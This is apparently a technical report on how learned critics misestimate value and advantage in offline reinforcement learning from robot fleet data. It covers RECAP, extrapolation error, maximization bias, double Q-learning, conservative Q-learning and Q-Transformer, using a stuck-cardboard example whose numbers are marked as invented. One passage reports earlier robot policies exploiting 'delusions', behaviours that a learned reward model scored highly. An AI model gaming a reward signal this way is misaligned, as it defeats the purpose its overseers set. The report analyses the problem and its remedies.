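# Value and advantage estimation errors in offline reinforcement learning from robot deployment data

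## How a learned critic scores robot experience

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program using a numerical reward instead of a list of correct answers. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and takes no new actions during training. In robotics, the program is a policy, which chooses the robot's movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that map camera images and a text instruction to actions.

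Offline reinforcement learning suits anyone who runs a fleet of robots, because working robots produce recordings all day. But much of the recorded work is mediocre or failed, and a policy that copied all of it would repeat the mistakes. A second neural network, called the critic, estimates how well a task will go from a given situation or after a given action. These estimates determine which recorded actions the next policy repeats, so an error in the critic can make the robot act wrongly.

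### The fleet loop

The company Physical Intelligence trained its model π\*0.6 with RECAP, a method that repeats a cycle of deployment, scoring and retraining (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π\*0.6*, 2026). In each round, robots attempt a task under the current policy, and in some attempts a human operator takes over to correct a mistake. The system logs the camera images, joint positions and actions from each full attempt, called an episode, and a person then records whether it succeeded. The engineers add the new episodes to everything they have already collected for the task and train the critic on the combined data. The critic scores every recorded action, and the engineers retrain the policy with those scores as an extra input and deploy the new policy on the robots.

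For a box-assembly task, the team ran two rounds, each with 600 autonomous trials and 360 trials with interventions. RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. These results show that the loop can work.

The deployed policy runs without the critic, using a fixed instruction to take high-advantage actions (a term defined below). The critic therefore adds no delay on the robot, but any errors it made during training are already part of the policy when the robot acts.

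Other fleets receive new policies more often. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept training the policy while 16 robots worked, and sent them a new version every 50 training steps.

### What the critic replaces

Even with a learned critic, RECAP needs people to judge whether each episode succeeded, reset the scene and step in with corrections. Amin and colleagues list this reliance on human effort as a limitation. People cannot also judge every step, because the robot's arms receive 50 commands a second and the tasks last 5 to 15 minutes. A single success-or-failure label therefore covers 15,000 to 45,000 steps. If every box-assembly trial ran to its ten-minute limit, one round would contain almost 29 million steps.

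A label at the end also gives little information about where things went wrong. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a robot that fails to insert a portafilter, the handled filter basket of an espresso machine, because it had earlier grasped the portafilter at a bad angle. The critic's job is to find the action responsible for a later outcome, a problem called credit assignment.

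People have tried scoring robot experience by hand. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to draw a curve of progress over the video of an episode. Although one annotator could cover hundreds of frames a minute, the team sketched only a subset of the episodes and trained a model to label the rest of the more than 400 hours of stored data.

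A fleet can also improve without a critic's step-by-step scores. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on 96 robots whose shared policy learned only from the actions in successful episodes. The system took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of a failed episode, searched for similar moments in successful episodes, and gave those moments more weight in training. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. But this method cannot mark down a clumsy action in an episode that happened to succeed, and its three-second window would miss a decisive mistake made a minute before the end, such as a bad grasp.

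### Two sheets stuck together

Box assembly supplies an example that can serve throughout. Physical Intelligence mentions that flattened boxes sometimes stick together, so that the robot picks up several and has to put the extra ones back. That much is real. **All the numbers in the example, here and wherever it returns, are invented.**

Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 episodes. In 990 of them, the robot lifts a single cardboard sheet and then produces a good box 90% of the time. In the other ten, it lifts two sheets stuck together, and most continuations from there fail. This is a rare state, meaning one that appears in few or none of the logged episodes.

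| What the robot does with the two sheets | Logged cases | True chance of a good box |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on folding | 8 | 0.05 |
| Puts one sheet back | 2 | 0.60 |
| Peels the sheets apart in mid-air | 0 | 0.02 |

Putting a sheet back works two times in three, and the robot then has its usual 90% chance of success, which gives the 0.60. Peeling the sheets apart is a bad idea, but the log contains no evidence of this because no robot in it has tried.

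### Return, value and advantage

The **return** is the sum of the rewards from one moment, t, to the end of the episode, T:

R(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

RECAP gives a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large penalty at a failed one, so its return measures mainly how much time remains before success. The stuck-sheets example uses something simpler: a reward of 1 at the end for a good box and 0 otherwise. Its expected return is then just the chance of success. (Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The formulas here leave it out.)

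The **state value**, V, is the expected return from a state s if a stated policy acts from there on. E stands for the average over everything that might happen next:

V(s) = E[ R(t), given state s at time t ]

The **action value**, Q, fixes the next action as well, and lets the policy take over afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(t), given state s and action a at time t ]

*TwinRL* (2026) states in its preliminaries that V is the average of Q over the actions the policy chooses. When the gripper holds the two sheets, a policy that carries on (Q = 0.05) 80% of the time and puts one back (Q = 0.60) 20% of the time has V = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

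The **advantage**, A, is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Putting a sheet back has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.16 = +0.44, and carrying on has 0.05 − 0.16 = −0.11. A 60% chance of success is poor for the task as a whole, but putting the sheet back scores well because advantage is measured against the usual chance from the same position, which is only 16%.

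"The policy" in these definitions needs care, because a fleet's log has many authors. The first version of the RECAP paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), *π\*0.6*, describes the reference policy as a mixture of human behaviour and previously deployed policies. This is the **data policy**, β:

β(a | s) = w₁(s) π₁(a | s) + w₂(s) π₂(a | s) + …

Each π is one source of actions, such as an operator or an old policy, and each weight w is that source's share of the visits to state s. A state's value depends on this mixture. If skilled operators had handled every case of stuck sheets and always put one back, the state's value would be 0.60 instead of 0.16.

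Robot policies rarely choose one command at a time. They output an **action chunk**, a short sequence of H actions that the robot executes together:

c(t) = [ a(t), a(t+1), …, a(t+H−1) ]

The chunk then takes the place of the single action in Q and A. **Offline learning**, finally, means that the policy for round k comes from the stored data D(k) alone, and that new experience arrives only between rounds:

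D(k) = D(k−1) plus the episodes that π(k−1) produced, and π(k) = Train( D(k) )

RECAP's critic estimates V and never Q, so it has to get the advantage indirectly. According to Amin and colleagues, the post-training stage compares the critic's estimates at two moments of the same recorded episode, N = 50 steps apart:

A ≈ r(t) + … + r(t+N−1) + V( s(t+N) ) − V( s(t) )

At 50 commands a second, this lookahead covers about one second. Physical Intelligence compares the value to the chance of winning a chess game from the current board, where a good move raises that chance. Each score requires two estimates from the critic, and the formula uses the one continuation recorded in the log to approximate the average over possible continuations.

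The definitions also depend on the critic's input containing the whole state. Amin and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and note that it is not true in general. The assumption matters when sheets stick together, because two sheets may look almost exactly like one from above.

### Recorded returns and bootstrapped estimates

Nobody can tell the critic the true value of a state, so training needs a substitute to aim at. There are two kinds, and *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, sets them side by side. A **Monte Carlo** target is the return that the log shows:

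V( s(t) ) ← r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

A **temporal-difference** target counts the rewards for one chunk only and then adds the critic's own estimate for the state that follows:

V( s(t) ) ← r(t) + … + r(t+H−1) + V( s(t+H) )

Bootstrapping means training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. RECAP's critic uses Monte Carlo targets instead. Q-Transformer, an earlier robot model from Google DeepMind, uses bootstrapping to train a critic that estimates Q.

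According to *ROVE*, Monte Carlo targets are unbiased when the log contains complete returns but can have high variance, while bootstrapping reduces the variance but introduces bias. In the ten stuck-sheets episodes, every Monte Carlo target is 1 or 0, and their average should be near 0.16. But with eight cases of carrying on and two of putting a sheet back, there is about a one in ten chance that all ten episodes fail. A critic that fitted such a log perfectly would give the state a value of zero, and the error would be undetectable from the log alone.

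Bootstrapping does better than Monte Carlo when a rare state leads back to a common one. Once the robot has put the extra sheet back, it is in the ordinary single-sheet position, and the critic's estimate for that position is based on 990 episodes rather than on the outcome of this one. But bootstrapping can do harm if the robot carries on with both sheets and, one chunk later, the camera shows what looks like a single sheet, neatly half folded. If the critic's estimate for that image is 0.85, the target for the stuck-sheets state also becomes 0.85, even though the episode ended in failure and the Monte Carlo target is 0.

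*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that, for models that predict the chance of success, the ideal temporal-difference target has the same expectation as the Monte Carlo target, and the two differ mainly in variance. The ideal target requires the next estimate to be right already. The paper also reports predictions from a model trained on each kind of target, for a failed episode in which the robot never managed a proper grasp. The Monte Carlo model's predictions were relatively high, while the temporal-difference model's stayed low. This is only one episode, but it is a reason not to assume that a critic is safe because its targets are true outcomes, since the network can still generalise badly from those targets.

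### Where error enters

Four different things can go wrong between the robot's attempt and the next policy, and it is easy to blame one for another.

The outcome label may be wrong. For example, an annotator may pass a box folded from two sheets at once because it looks finished. The problem can be worse when a learned model supplies the rewards. In early rounds of their work, Cabi and colleagues found policies exploiting "delusions", unwanted behaviours that the reward model scored highly. They corrected this by having people add annotations to the offending episodes, which typically took two or three cycles.

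The critic's value estimate may be wrong even when every label is correct. For example, the critic might assign 0.85 to a state where sheets are stuck together, close to the value for an ordinary single sheet, when the true value is 0.16.

The advantage is a difference between value estimates, so its error depends on how much the errors in those estimates differ. If the critic overrates both the stuck-sheets state and the state that follows carrying on by 0.5, the errors cancel and the advantage is still correct at −0.11. If it overrates only the later state, by 0.2, the advantage becomes 0.25 − 0.16 = +0.09. Carrying on then looks better than usual, and training may mark it as a good action, which is a false positive. Because smaller value errors can produce a worse advantage estimate, a critic's average accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its advantages.

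Finally, the policy may act wrongly even when the advantage is correct. RECAP gives the policy a short text input that labels the advantage as positive or negative, and at deployment this input is always set to positive. In the example, the log contains only two cases of a positive action with two sheets in the gripper, compared with 990 episodes of ordinary folding. When the gripper holds two sheets at deployment, the policy may well produce the ordinary folding motion despite the positive input.

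Better annotation can fix mistaken outcome labels, which are errors in the data. From here on, this report covers learning errors in the value, in the advantage and in the policy's use of the advantage, all of which can occur even when every label in the log is correct.

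## Why value estimates run too high on actions missing from the data

A critic that estimates Q can assign a value to any action, including one no robot has tried, and its estimates for untried actions tend to be too high. Researchers often call the whole problem overestimation, but three mechanisms contribute to it, and fixing one can leave the others in place. Extrapolation error arises where data are missing, maximization bias comes from choosing the highest of several noisy estimates, and propagation passes errors back to earlier states.

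### Targets that include an untried action

Critics of this kind usually learn by Q-learning, which trains each estimate towards a bootstrapped value called the Bellman target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × [ highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ ]

The state s, action a, reward r and next state s′ come from the log, but the next action a′ does not. The formula takes the highest estimate among all actions possible in s′, including actions no robot has performed. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

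In the stuck-sheets example, suppose the critic has learned the correct values for the two logged actions, 0.05 for carrying on and 0.60 for putting one sheet back. For the untried action, peeling the sheets apart, it happens to output 0.70 instead of the true 0.02. The target for the lift that led here is the highest of these estimates, 0.70 (ignoring the discount). A policy that followed this critic would peel the sheets apart and produce a good box one time in fifty.

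Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and gave three related causes. First, the log may have no data near the chosen action, as with peeling. Second, a few logged outcomes can misrepresent an action's true chance of success. If both logged cases of putting one sheet back happened to succeed, a critic that fitted them exactly would learn a value of 1. Third, training samples the log uniformly, so the network fits well on the data policy's common actions but may fit poorly on those a new policy would choose.

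RECAP's critic learns from recorded returns and never uses this target. Extrapolation alone does not explain why the estimates are too high, since a network can underestimate values as easily as it can overestimate them.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose that ten actions all have a true value of 0, and that the critic's estimate of each contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is not:

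E[ highest of 10 estimates ] ≈ 1.54 × 0.1 ≈ 0.15

The factor 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. The bias would be about 0.06 with two actions and about 0.25 with a hundred. The bias occurs even if the log contains every action.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) made the original argument in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that for n equally good actions, with errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the average overestimation in the target is γε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The bias shrinks when one action is clearly the best. They expected it to be near its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many movements are about equally good. Much robot manipulation is probably similar, because moving a gripper one millimetre to the left seldom changes the outcome.

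Maximization also turns extrapolation error into overestimation. Suppose nine of the ten actions are well covered by the log, with noise of 0.02, and the tenth is unlogged, with noise of 0.3. The nine logged actions alone would produce a bias of 0.03. Adding the unlogged action raises the bias to about 0.135, and that action has the highest estimate 46% of the time. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that unfamiliar actions carry greater uncertainty and therefore tend to bring larger errors into the target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates the two problems, explaining that maximization picks out optimistic errors in any setting and that in offline learning the chosen action may also lie outside the data.

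### How errors reach earlier states

An inflated value becomes part of the target for the state before it. If every application of the Bellman target (a backup) adds a bias b, the total approaches

b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.98 this is 50b. A bias of 0.15 would grow to 7.5, in a task whose return cannot exceed 1.

Thrun and Schwartz saw errors of this size in a simulated robot that had five actions and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for a collision. One type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more. Even with the method that worked best, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above.

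Engineers can stop the runaway growth by bounding the critic's output, for example by squashing every estimate into the range from 0 to 1. But a bound does not correct the ranking of actions, and if the estimates cluster near 1, good and bad actions become hard to tell apart.

Propagation affects every kind of error, including errors that are zero on average. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact rule for a deterministic chain of states with a known final value and no discount. The error in a state's value is the sum of the residuals from that state to the end of the episode, where a residual is the gap between an estimate and its one-step target. Independent residuals that average zero partly cancel, so the error grows with the square root of the number of steps, whereas the error from a constant bias grows in proportion to the number of steps.

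If the residuals are about 0.01 at each of 10,000 steps, the first state's value will be wrong by about 1 when they are independent and by about 100 when they all have the same sign. Even an error of 1 makes the value useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Training minimises the average squared residual, which is only 0.0001 in both cases. As Xu and colleagues point out, a small training loss does not mean the values are accurate.

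A discount limits the accumulation of error to roughly the last 1/(1 − γ) steps, but in long robot tasks, a discount strong enough to help leaves little of a distant reward's value. At 50 commands a second and γ = 0.98, a success ten seconds away keeps only 0.004% of its value. Action chunks are a better way to shorten the chain of backups, because each backup covers a whole chunk. With 50 commands per chunk, a five-minute task needs 300 backups instead of 15,000.

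Experiments confirm that the length of the bootstrapping chain matters. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared one-step targets with targets that add up several logged rewards before bootstrapping. Errors accumulated under the one-step targets, and larger networks or lower learning rates helped little or not at all. The drawback of longer targets is that they include the consequences of any poor actions the data policy took along the way.

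Xu and colleagues therefore extend a target through a logged action only if the critic scores that action at least as high as the best of several actions sampled from an imitation of the data policy. This method beat both one-step and fixed multi-step targets on long simulated tasks, although most of its targets still covered only one or a few steps. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) instead pulls a one-step critic's estimates towards those of a second critic that scores whole chunks. Both methods reduce error propagation, but neither supplies the missing outcomes of untried actions.

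### Learning from another agent's data

Fujimoto and colleagues ran the experiments that made extrapolation error widely known. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network learns Q and another learns to output the action with the highest Q. Their main test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In each experiment, one agent collected the data and a second agent learned from it without acting.

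| Experiment | Data for the second agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All 1 million steps of the first agent's training, with large random variations added to its actions | Performed worse than the first agent, with highly unstable values |
| Concurrent | The same data as the first agent, at the same time, over 1 million steps | Performed much worse in every trial, with diverging values |
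| Imitation | 1 million steps from a trained expert | Failed to learn, with rapidly diverging values |

Each experiment used five random seeds and a discount factor of 0.99. The team tested the agents for ten episodes every 5,000 steps. The paper plots the returns but does not list them in a table.

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data and differed only in their initial random weights and in which of them chose the actions. The imitation result gives the most reason to doubt that good data will solve the problem. An expert's log contains few mistakes, so it has little evidence to lower a high estimate for a bad action.

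The team proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) as a remedy. A generative model, trained on the log, produces actions like those the data policy took in similar states. A second network adjusts each action slightly, and BCQ selects only from these adjusted actions, taking the one with the highest estimated value. In all three experiments, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. The team also proved that, in a deterministic environment, a policy restricted to logged state-action pairs has no extrapolation error. The proof does not cover robots that handle cardboard, because the same grasp can have different outcomes.

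Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, described how the error builds up over successive rounds of Q-learning:

error in round k ≤ new error in round k + γ × (largest expected error at the next state in round k − 1)

Value estimates for actions missing from the data are likely to have large errors, because training never compares those estimates with an outcome. A standard algorithm trained on expert data from a simulated running robot produced very large estimates, while its actual returns were negative. Adding more expert data did not help. Standard algorithms often did well on data from a random policy, which covers all the actions.

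The team's own method, BEAR, allows any action that the data policy took with reasonable probability. They say that BCQ in effect also keeps the new policy close to the data policy's action frequencies. With the stuck sheets, the data policy usually carries on, so a policy held near those frequencies would keep making that mistake. BEAR would let the new policy put a sheet back every time, while still excluding the peeling motion. On a million steps from a partly trained policy, BEAR consistently outperformed BCQ, although BEAR's performance sometimes declined in long training runs.

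### What later work confirmed and revised

Those experiments are seven or eight years old and used small networks and simulated bodies, but the failure has persisted. A follow-up, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found that when all the data came from a single policy, even the methods designed for fixed data failed to outperform that policy.

The explanation for the passive agent's failure has changed more. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active agent, but it strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the games. Giving the passive agent the active agent's bootstrap targets eliminated its overestimation relative to the active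 agent, but most of the performance gap remained.

In another test, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a capable agent's network and kept training the copy on data from the original. Performance collapsed even when they replaced bootstrapping with plain regression on recorded returns. The copy predicted the common actions well but misjudged the rare ones, and its policy then picked some of those. The team concluded that the main cause is a network extrapolating from data with poor coverage, and that bootstrapping amplifies the failure. So training a fleet's Q critic on true outcomes is not enough to make it safe if the policy can still choose whichever action scores highest.

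The formula b/(1 − γ) treats the bias at each backup as fixed, but Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* how the bias can amplify itself. The same network weights produce both the estimate and its target, so an update that raises the estimate for a logged action may raise the target even more. The gap then widens with every update, and the values can grow without limit. In one run, they used updates 450 to 500 to predict a breakdown at update 605, and training collapsed there. Their analysis leaves out the slowly updated copy of the critic that most practical systems use for targets.

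Yue and colleagues found that layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, largely prevented this divergence. It helped most when they kept only 1% of the data. In that setting, one standard method's total score over nine simulated tasks rose from about 50 to 300. But stable values can still favour the wrong action. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that logged actions averaged about 60 to 80% of the maximum possible size, while the actions with the highest estimates were almost always at the limit of the allowed range, with or without layer normalisation.

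### Why trying the action usually helps

A robot that learns while it works can correct extrapolation error through its own attempts. If its critic overestimates the value of peeling the sheets apart, the robot will try it and fail. The failure enters the data, and the estimate falls from 0.70 towards 0.02. The attempt wastes some cardboard but produces the example that the critic lacked. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such optimism can even be useful online, as a way of exploring.

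When the log is fixed, the policy's preference for peeling produces no new data. The critic's estimate of 0.70 can stay in the training targets for thousands of updates with no real attempt to correct it. A fleet that retrains in rounds has the same problem within each round, but deploying the next policy may provide the missing attempts.

Online correction works mainly on overestimates, because a policy avoids actions its critic underestimates and so collects no evidence about them. It also requires the situation to recur, and the stuck sheets appear in only one episode in a hundred. It does not remove maximization bias either. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, compared DDPG's value estimates with its actual returns during online learning and found clear overestimation on both simulated robots they examined.

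### Using two critics

The classical remedy for maximization bias, from *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010), trains two critics and uses one to select the next action and the other to evaluate it. In the example with ten worthless actions, the first critic picks the action whose noise is highest, but the second critic's noise for that action is independent and averages zero, so the bias disappears. If the actions differ in true value, this method can underestimate the best action's value, because the first critic sometimes selects a worse one.

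Double DQN, a popular later version of Double Q-learning, avoids training a second critic by using an older copy of the first. The two copies make similar errors, so some of the bias remains. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trains two critics instead. Its agent overestimated less than Double DQN and scored higher on 47 of 57 Atari games, though it learned online.

For continuous robot actions, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger found that the Double DQN approach offered little improvement. Their alternative, clipped double Q-learning, uses the lower of two estimates:

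Q(s, a) ← r + γ × min[ Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) ]

Here a′ is the action that the policy chooses in s′. The team preferred underestimates to overestimates because a policy avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread those errors. Offline, though, an action with a low estimate may be the right one. The logs contain only two cases of putting a sheet back, and if both critics underestimate its value, the policy may never learn to recover.

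Everything depends on how far the two critics' errors are independent. The ten-action example shows this if the first critic always selects the action:

| Estimate in the target | Average bias, independent errors | Average bias, errors with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First critic alone | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Second critic (double Q-learning) | 0 | 0.14 |
| Lower of the two (clipped) | −0.005 | 0.13 |

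Critics trained on the same log and targets are unlikely to make independent errors about an action missing from the log. If the true value of peeling is 0.02 and two critics estimate it at 0.72 and 0.68, taking the minimum only reduces the error from 0.70 to 0.66. Larger ensembles have the same weakness when their members extrapolate similarly.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

All of these remedies mainly address the choice between actions. That is enough when the state is familiar and only the action is new. For example, 990 episodes show what robots normally do with a single sheet in the gripper, so a method like BCQ can exclude unusual motions.

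Suppose the gripper holds three sheets stuck together, which has never happened in the log. There are then no logged actions for this state to stay within. BCQ's generative model would still generate an action, probably the ordinary folding motion, because the image resembles a single sheet. That action would look typical of the data but could ruin the box. The two stuck sheets are a milder case of the same problem, since ten episodes may be too few for the generative model to learn that this state is different.

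During offline training, s′ always comes from the log, so the Bellman target never includes an unlogged state. New states appear once the policy is running. Ostrovski and colleagues describe how small errors in a network's output change the agent's behaviour and lead it into states that its training data covered poorly, where it makes further errors. Training can therefore finish with no sign of trouble in the critic's targets, and the problem appears only when the policy runs on the robots.

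*SMAC* (2026) sorts most offline methods into those that keep the policy's actions close to the data, those that restrict which actions can enter the target, and those that deliberately lower the values of unlogged actions. Conservative Q-learning belongs to the last group, and implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating unlogged actions in its targets. All of these methods address unlogged actions. BCQ also tries to steer the policy away from unfamiliar states by giving extra weight in its targets to the lower of two critics' estimates, which helps only if the critics disagree in those states. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that BEAR does not directly constrain which states the policy visits, and left that problem to future work.

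## Q-Transformer and conservative values for fleet data

In *Q-Transformer*, Chebotar, Vuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) trained a large action-value critic on a robot fleet's logs, which combined human demonstrations with failed attempts by 13 robots. The system has no separate policy network, so the robot performs whichever action the critic scores highest, even if that score is an overestimate.

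### One action dimension at a time

Each action of these robots consists of eight numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation, one for how far it closes, and one that ends the episode. Q-Transformer divides the range of each number into 256 bins. Scoring every combination would take 256⁸ values, or about 18 billion billion. The method avoids this by treating each dimension as if it were a separate time step, which leaves only 8 × 256 = 2,048 values per action. The robot chooses an action as follows:

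1. The network receives recent camera images and a text instruction, and outputs a value for each of the 256 bins of the first dimension.
2. The system picks the bin with the highest value and feeds that choice back into the network.
3. The network scores the bins of the second dimension given the first choice, and the process repeats until all eight dimensions have a bin.
4. The robot carries out the complete action. It does this three times a second.

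Training follows the same order. For the first seven dimensions, the target is the highest value available in the next dimension of the same action:

Q(s, a₁…aᵢ) ← highest Q(s, a₁…aᵢ, aᵢ₊₁) over the 256 bins of dimension i + 1

For the eighth, the target moves on to the next state:

Q(s, a₁…a₈) ← r + γ × [ highest Q(s′, a′₁) over the 256 bins of dimension 1 ]

The subscripts number the action dimensions. The reward is 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 otherwise. The discount of 0.98 applies between time steps but not between dimensions within a step. Chebotar and colleagues prove that, with exact values, choosing one dimension at a time finds the same best action as searching all combinations.

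A sigmoid function maps every output into the range from 0 to 1, so a value resembles a discounted probability of success. Episodes last 35 steps on average, so discounting reduces the value of a first action that guarantees success to about 0.50. No bound on the output prevents a bad action from scoring higher than a good one.

Suppose that peeling the stuck sheets apart begins with an upward movement and putting one back begins with a downward one. The critic wrongly gives peeling 0.70 and correctly gives putting a sheet back 0.60. The value of a bin in the first dimension is the highest value of any action that begins with it, so the upward bin gets 0.70 and the policy chooses it. The remaining choices can then only complete an upward movement. Because the policy always takes the highest-valued bin and has no imitation term favouring what robots usually do here, it will make the same mistake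 whenever it sees the same image.

Splitting the action also lengthens the chain of backups, from 35 per episode to 280. The team therefore tried a version whose targets skip ahead to the next time step. On real robots, it succeeded in 94% of attempts to pick up an object and 88% of attempts to move one object near another. The original version reached 97% and 80% on the same tasks, but needed about four times as many training steps, which took 163 hours.

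### Conservative Q-learning

To keep untried actions from winning, Q-Transformer adapts a method by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the usual squared error. In one of its main versions, the loss is

loss = α × [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over logged actions ] + ½ × [ Q(s, a) − target ]²

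The sum runs over all possible actions, and its logarithm roughly follows the highest value among them. Minimising the logarithm therefore lowers the values of the highest-scoring actions. The next term pushes the values of the logged actions back up, and α sets the strength of both terms.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the critic's estimate of the policy's average value is no higher than the true value. The critic can still overestimate individual logged actions, because the loss raises their values. Removing that part of the loss would give a lower bound for every action, but the estimates would be lower than necessary. The proof requires a smaller α as the log grows.

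CQL outperformed other methods most on logs that mix several sources, as a fleet's log does. On data from random and expert policies for a simulated two-legged walker, it scored 91.1 on a normalised scale, while the next-best method scored 2.7. On logs from a single policy, it roughly matched the best earlier methods or beat them slightly.

However, the penalty depends on how often an action appears in the log, regardless of how well the action turned out. Its push on each action is proportional to the difference between the action's share of the exponentials in the sum and its share of the log. The shares for the two stuck sheets are as follows.

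| Action | Critic's value | Share of the sum | Share of the log | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on folding | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.80 | Strong push up |
| Puts one sheet back | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.20 | Push down |
| Peels the sheets apart | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0 | Strong push down |

The penalty lowers the value of peeling, as intended, but it also raises the value of the common mistake and lowers the value of the rare recovery. For these two logged actions, the squared error limits the changes, and α determines how large they are. Nothing limits the decrease for peeling, so its value can fall below 0 even though no episode can return less than 0.

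### Pulling untried actions towards zero

Chebotar and colleagues wanted to avoid such impossible values. Their penalty pulls the value of every unlogged action towards the lowest return that the task allows, which is 0:

loss = ½ × E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ], a drawn from β, + (α / 2) × E[ (Q(s, a) − 0)² ], a drawn from β̃

Here β is the data policy, and β̃ is a distribution that favours the actions β rarely takes, in proportion to 1 − β(a | s). In practice, the team treats the recorded bin as the only logged one for each training example and pulls the other 255 towards 0. For one dimension, with α = 1, this gives

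loss = ½ × [ Q(logged bin) − target ]² + 1/(2 × 255) × [ sum of Q² over the other 255 bins ]

If the critic could store a separate value for every state and bin, the solution would be simple. Each value would equal its target multiplied by a factor m:

m = β / (β + α β̃)

| How often the log contains this bin in this state | Share of the target that the value keeps |
|---|---|
| 20% of visits | 98% |
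| 1% of visits | 72% |
| 0.1% of visits | 20% |
| Never | 0% |

The value of peeling drops from 0.70 to 0, which is almost exactly right. Putting a sheet back appears in two of the ten stuck-sheets cases, so its value ends at 0.59, which is 98% of its target.

That second result requires the critic to distinguish two sheets from one. If it can't, putting a sheet back appears in only two of 1,000 visits and keeps 34% of its target, or 0.20, so the critic would undervalue the one action that works. The penalty is most likely to cause this error in rare states, where the right response is often unusual too.

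### Results from the fleet

The demonstrations comprised about 38,000 successful episodes covering more than 700 tasks, such as opening drawers and moving objects around a counter, with at most 100 episodes per task. The robots had also collected episodes on their own using imitation policies. From these, the team kept about 20,000 failures and discarded the successes, so that Q-Transformer would not train on more successful episodes than the imitation method it was compared with.

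The comparison used three other methods. RT-1 imitates the demonstrations with a similar network. Decision Transformer learns to predict actions given the return that followed them, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating unlogged actions. Decision Transformer and IQL also learned from the failures.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Q-Transformer | Decision Transformer | IQL | RT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
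| Move objects into or out of drawers | 18 | 64% | 49% | 11% | 17% |
| Open and close drawers | 7 | 33% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Move one object near another | 47 | 71% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Reported average | 72 | 56% | 33% | 27% | 25% |

The paper describes the last row as an average over 72 tasks, but the figures are unweighted averages of the three rows above. Weighting each row by its number of tasks gives about 66% for Q-Transformer, 39% for Decision Transformer, 43% for IQL and 42% for RT-1. Q-Transformer still ranks first by a wide margin, but Decision Transformer falls from second place to last.

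The result is harder to interpret because every success in the log came from a human operator and every failure from a robot policy. A critic could therefore predict outcomes well by recognising how people move the arm, without learning which movements cause a task to fail. That might still produce a good policy, since the operators were skilled, but it would not help the critic choose between two actions that a robot policy might take.

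A larger experiment avoided this problem by including successful autonomous episodes, for a total of about 115,000 successes and 185,000 failures. Q-Transformer succeeded 88% of the time, RT-1 82% and Decision Transformer 78%. Q-Transformer's lead over imitation was much smaller than before, probably because RT-1 now had plenty of good examples to copy. The team trained each model only once because of the cost, so the six-point lead over RT-1 could be partly due to chance.

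### What happened without each part

Q-Transformer tested its components on a simulated picking task. About 8% of the episodes were human demonstrations, and the rest were replays of those demonstrations with noise added to the actions.

Performance collapsed without the conservative term. Chebotar and colleagues attribute the collapse to overestimated values of rare actions, which spread through the whole Q-function. Earlier work had found this failure in small networks, and it also occurred in this large Transformer, even though the model's outputs could not exceed 1.

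Replacing the new penalty with the standard CQL version reduced the success rate to about 8%, roughly the share of demonstrations in the log. The team thinks the policy had gone back to copying the data. They attribute this to the standard penalty raising the value of every logged action while lowering the values of the others, which makes it hard to keep the value low for a logged action that fails. Carrying on with two stuck sheets is one such action.

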